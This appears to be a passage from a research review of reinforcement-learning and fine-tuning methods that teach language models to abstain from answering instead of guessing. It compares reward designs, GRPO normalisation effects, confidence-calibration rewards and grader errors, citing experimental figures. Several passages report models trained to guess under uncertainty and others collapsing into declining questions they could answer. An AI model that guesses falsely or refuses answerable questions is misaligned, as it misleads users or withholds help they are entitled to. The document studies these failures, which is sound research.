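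These students differed in more than the use of rewards. Training on short answers seems to have stopped the student from reasoning before it answered, since SFT on true answers alone cut its mathematics score from 83% to 16%. Targets that included the student's own reasoning largely preserved its ability. The threshold for abstaining also differed. Wei and colleagues labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, whereas their reward made abstaining worthwhile below 50% confidence. The labels therefore trained the student to attempt even questions it would almost always get wrong. A fairer test would include reasoning in the targets and label a question unknown if the student answered it correctly less than half the time.

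*KARL* adjusts the reward to what the student can currently do. If any answer in the group is right, abstaining is penalized as much as a false answer. If none is right, abstaining earns a reward of 1. An initial stage scores answers to part of the data only as right or wrong, to build accuracy before the student learns to abstain. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B trained this way gave 42.7% right and 16.7% false answers, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed three-level reward. *KARL* presents this as the better trade-off, but it is better only if a false answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

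### Rewards that increase guessing

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually scores answers only as right or wrong. In the *KARL* experiments, that scoring raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions from 38.7% to 56.3% and reduced its abstentions from 6% to zero. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found a similar drop in abstention on unanswerable word problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of them before training on competition mathematics and 8% afterward. AbstentionBench also found that reasoning training made models abstain less.

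Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded the model for declining them. The same student now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on ordinary grade-school problems was 85% instead of 90%. It also declined 99% of a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. A 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly benefited, declining only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

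This does not show that the student learned to recognise gaps in its memory. On solvable problems, declining earned the same reward as a false answer, so the student lost nothing by guessing. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so it could not detect whether the student also declined answerable ones.

Warning an already trained model about penalties may not undo its habit of answering when it should abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models mathematics, medical and science questions and warned them of penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

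### Too few abstentions, or too many

A reward can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, on mathematics problems. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of them, despite being prompted to abstain when unsure. At that rate, sampling eight answers per problem would produce an abstention for only about one problem in 400. After training, the model never abstained.

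Jha and colleagues added a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage in which a random 30% of targets were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the student model declined 39% of problems and got 57% of the rest right, while a student that skipped SFT answered every problem and got 66% right. Accuracy was even lower, at 39%, when the "I don't know" targets were assigned to questions the model had failed, perhaps because the model abstained on about 60% of questions after that SFT stage. The test had only about 100 questions, but the examples seem to have reduced the student's ability by more than the reward restored.

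On multiple-choice medical questions, both models in the study already abstained sometimes, and the danger was that they would abstain too often. The penalty for a false answer was 1 throughout.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence at which answering pays (%) | Granite 2B declined (%) | Qwen3 4B declined (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 78 | 16 |
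| 0.3 | 65 | 100 | 41 |

Before training, Granite answered 45% of the questions correctly and Qwen 65%. Granite abstained much more often once the threshold rose above its average accuracy, while the threshold for Qwen never rose above Qwen's average accuracy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive a condition that fits this pattern. If answering every question would score worse than abstaining on every question, training can push a model to abstain even on questions it knows.

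This happens because the student uses the same weights for every question, so negative rewards on hard questions make it less likely to answer easy ones too. Let $A$ be the probability that the student answers. The reward's effect on the choice to answer is proportional to $A(1-A)$, which is 0.25 when $A$ is one half and about 0.001 when $A$ is 0.001. Once answers become rare, successes on easy questions therefore do little to make them more common. Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the student close to its starting point, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

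Che and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 500 test questions with 94% to 97% accuracy when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of choosing to answer them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, and it never recovered. When they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering, but started again after more than 6,000 steps. They built the training mixture to meet their condition and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so ordinary training may be less likely to cause this collapse.

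GRPO can also change the intended penalty, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 earns $r$ and the other 15 are abstentions worth 0. Its adjusted score is

$$\frac{r - r/16}{|r|\sqrt{15}/16} = \pm\sqrt{15}$$

The size of $r$ cancels out, so a false answer with a 3-point penalty counts as much as a right answer worth 1 point, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 50%. When answers are rare, GRPO therefore trains the student to answer at 60% confidence, which the penalty was supposed to prevent. *TruthRL* avoids this distortion because its penalty is already 1.

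A model that declines most questions under a harsh penalty for wrong answers may start answering again as training continues. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10. It declined 97% of the easy ones around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. On harder mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model gave false answers 11.4% of the time with no penalty, 6.25% with a penalty of 1 and 2.75% with a penalty of 10. Introducing the penalty of 1 lowered the share of right answers by about 1 percentage point, and raising it to 10 lowered the share by about 25 more.

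*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward that should have made always abstaining the best policy, since expressing uncertainty earned 1, the same as a right answer. Yet Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure subjects, and on 27.5% of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. According to the paper, the model could raise its reward with the least change by keeping the answers it was confident about. If so, the result depended on where training stopped as well as on the reward.

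### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Another approach has the student answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is false. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

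The average reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The student therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the chance that it is right. If that chance is 40%, saying "40%" scores 0.16 on average and saying "90%" scores −0.09. A logarithmic penalty would not work, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would average −0.19, while an answer sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0.

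Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the needed information. With the confidence reward, accuracy was 62%, close to the 63% from right-or-wrong rewards, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3. Across six other question sets on new subjects, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, right-or-wrong rewards widened the gap from the base model's 40 points to 46, while the confidence reward narrowed it to 21. That gap is still too large for a 75% threshold to be dependable.

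A developer can apply the threshold after training and change it without retraining. Che and colleagues recommend this design because a student that always answers in training can't learn to stop answering. They give right answers twice the weight because the slope of $p^2$ is zero at $p = 0$, so the reward would otherwise barely increase as the student began to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. After training, their 7-billion-parameter student answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. But they read its confidence from its internal state and did not test confidence stated in words.

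Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite ranking on mathematics, where rewarding abstention beat stated confidence whenever errors carried a penalty. Their student was already about 89% accurate without a penalty, so answering every question would have lost points only at the highest penalty they used. Rewarding abstention may work well for students that are usually right and badly for those that are usually wrong.

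### Mistakes by the grader

All these thresholds assume accurate grading. If a grader accepts a share $f$ of false answers and rejects a share $m$ of right ones, answering pays when

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, a grader that accepts 30% of false answers lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 64%. If it accepts more than 75% of them, every guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. A grader that rejects 30% of right answers but makes no other mistakes gives answering a lower expected score than abstaining, even when the student is certain.

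Strict grading may teach a model to decline almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a fixed rule, the student model declined about 96% of questions and got almost none right. They attribute this to the rule failing to recognise partly correct answers.

Human graders may be more likely to accept fluent falsehoods, especially if, like InstructGPT's annotators, they weren't chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The conservative approach would be to give no credit for claims a grader can't verify, but this would also discourage the student from stating true but obscure facts.

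### Whether better targets and rewards add to each other

Becker and colleagues leave open whether factuality rewards would add to the gains from knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, because the OLMo 3 checkpoints they tested had not first been fine-tuned on knowledge-aligned targets.

Examples and rewards could plausibly help each other teach abstention. Recall Rewrite, which keeps only claims the base model can recall, could give reinforcement learning the abstentions it needs without randomly placed labels. In a test with real and invented concepts, the Recall Rewrite student declined 66% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% for the student trained on the original answers. It also declined more questions about real concepts, so only 71% of its refusals were justified, compared with 79% for the other student. A three-level reward could correct some of the unjustified refusals,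 because it discourages abstaining when the student's other attempts at a question are mostly right.

The order of training and the scoring would matter. Right-or-wrong rewards after Recall Rewrite would probably remove the caution it had taught, as they did in Shi and colleagues' experiments. A harsh penalty for false answers could make an already cautious student stop answering. A direct test would train one group of students on the original targets and another on Recall Rewrite targets, then train part of each group with right-or-wrong rewards and the rest with three-level rewards, and count right answers, false answers and refusals on the same questions.
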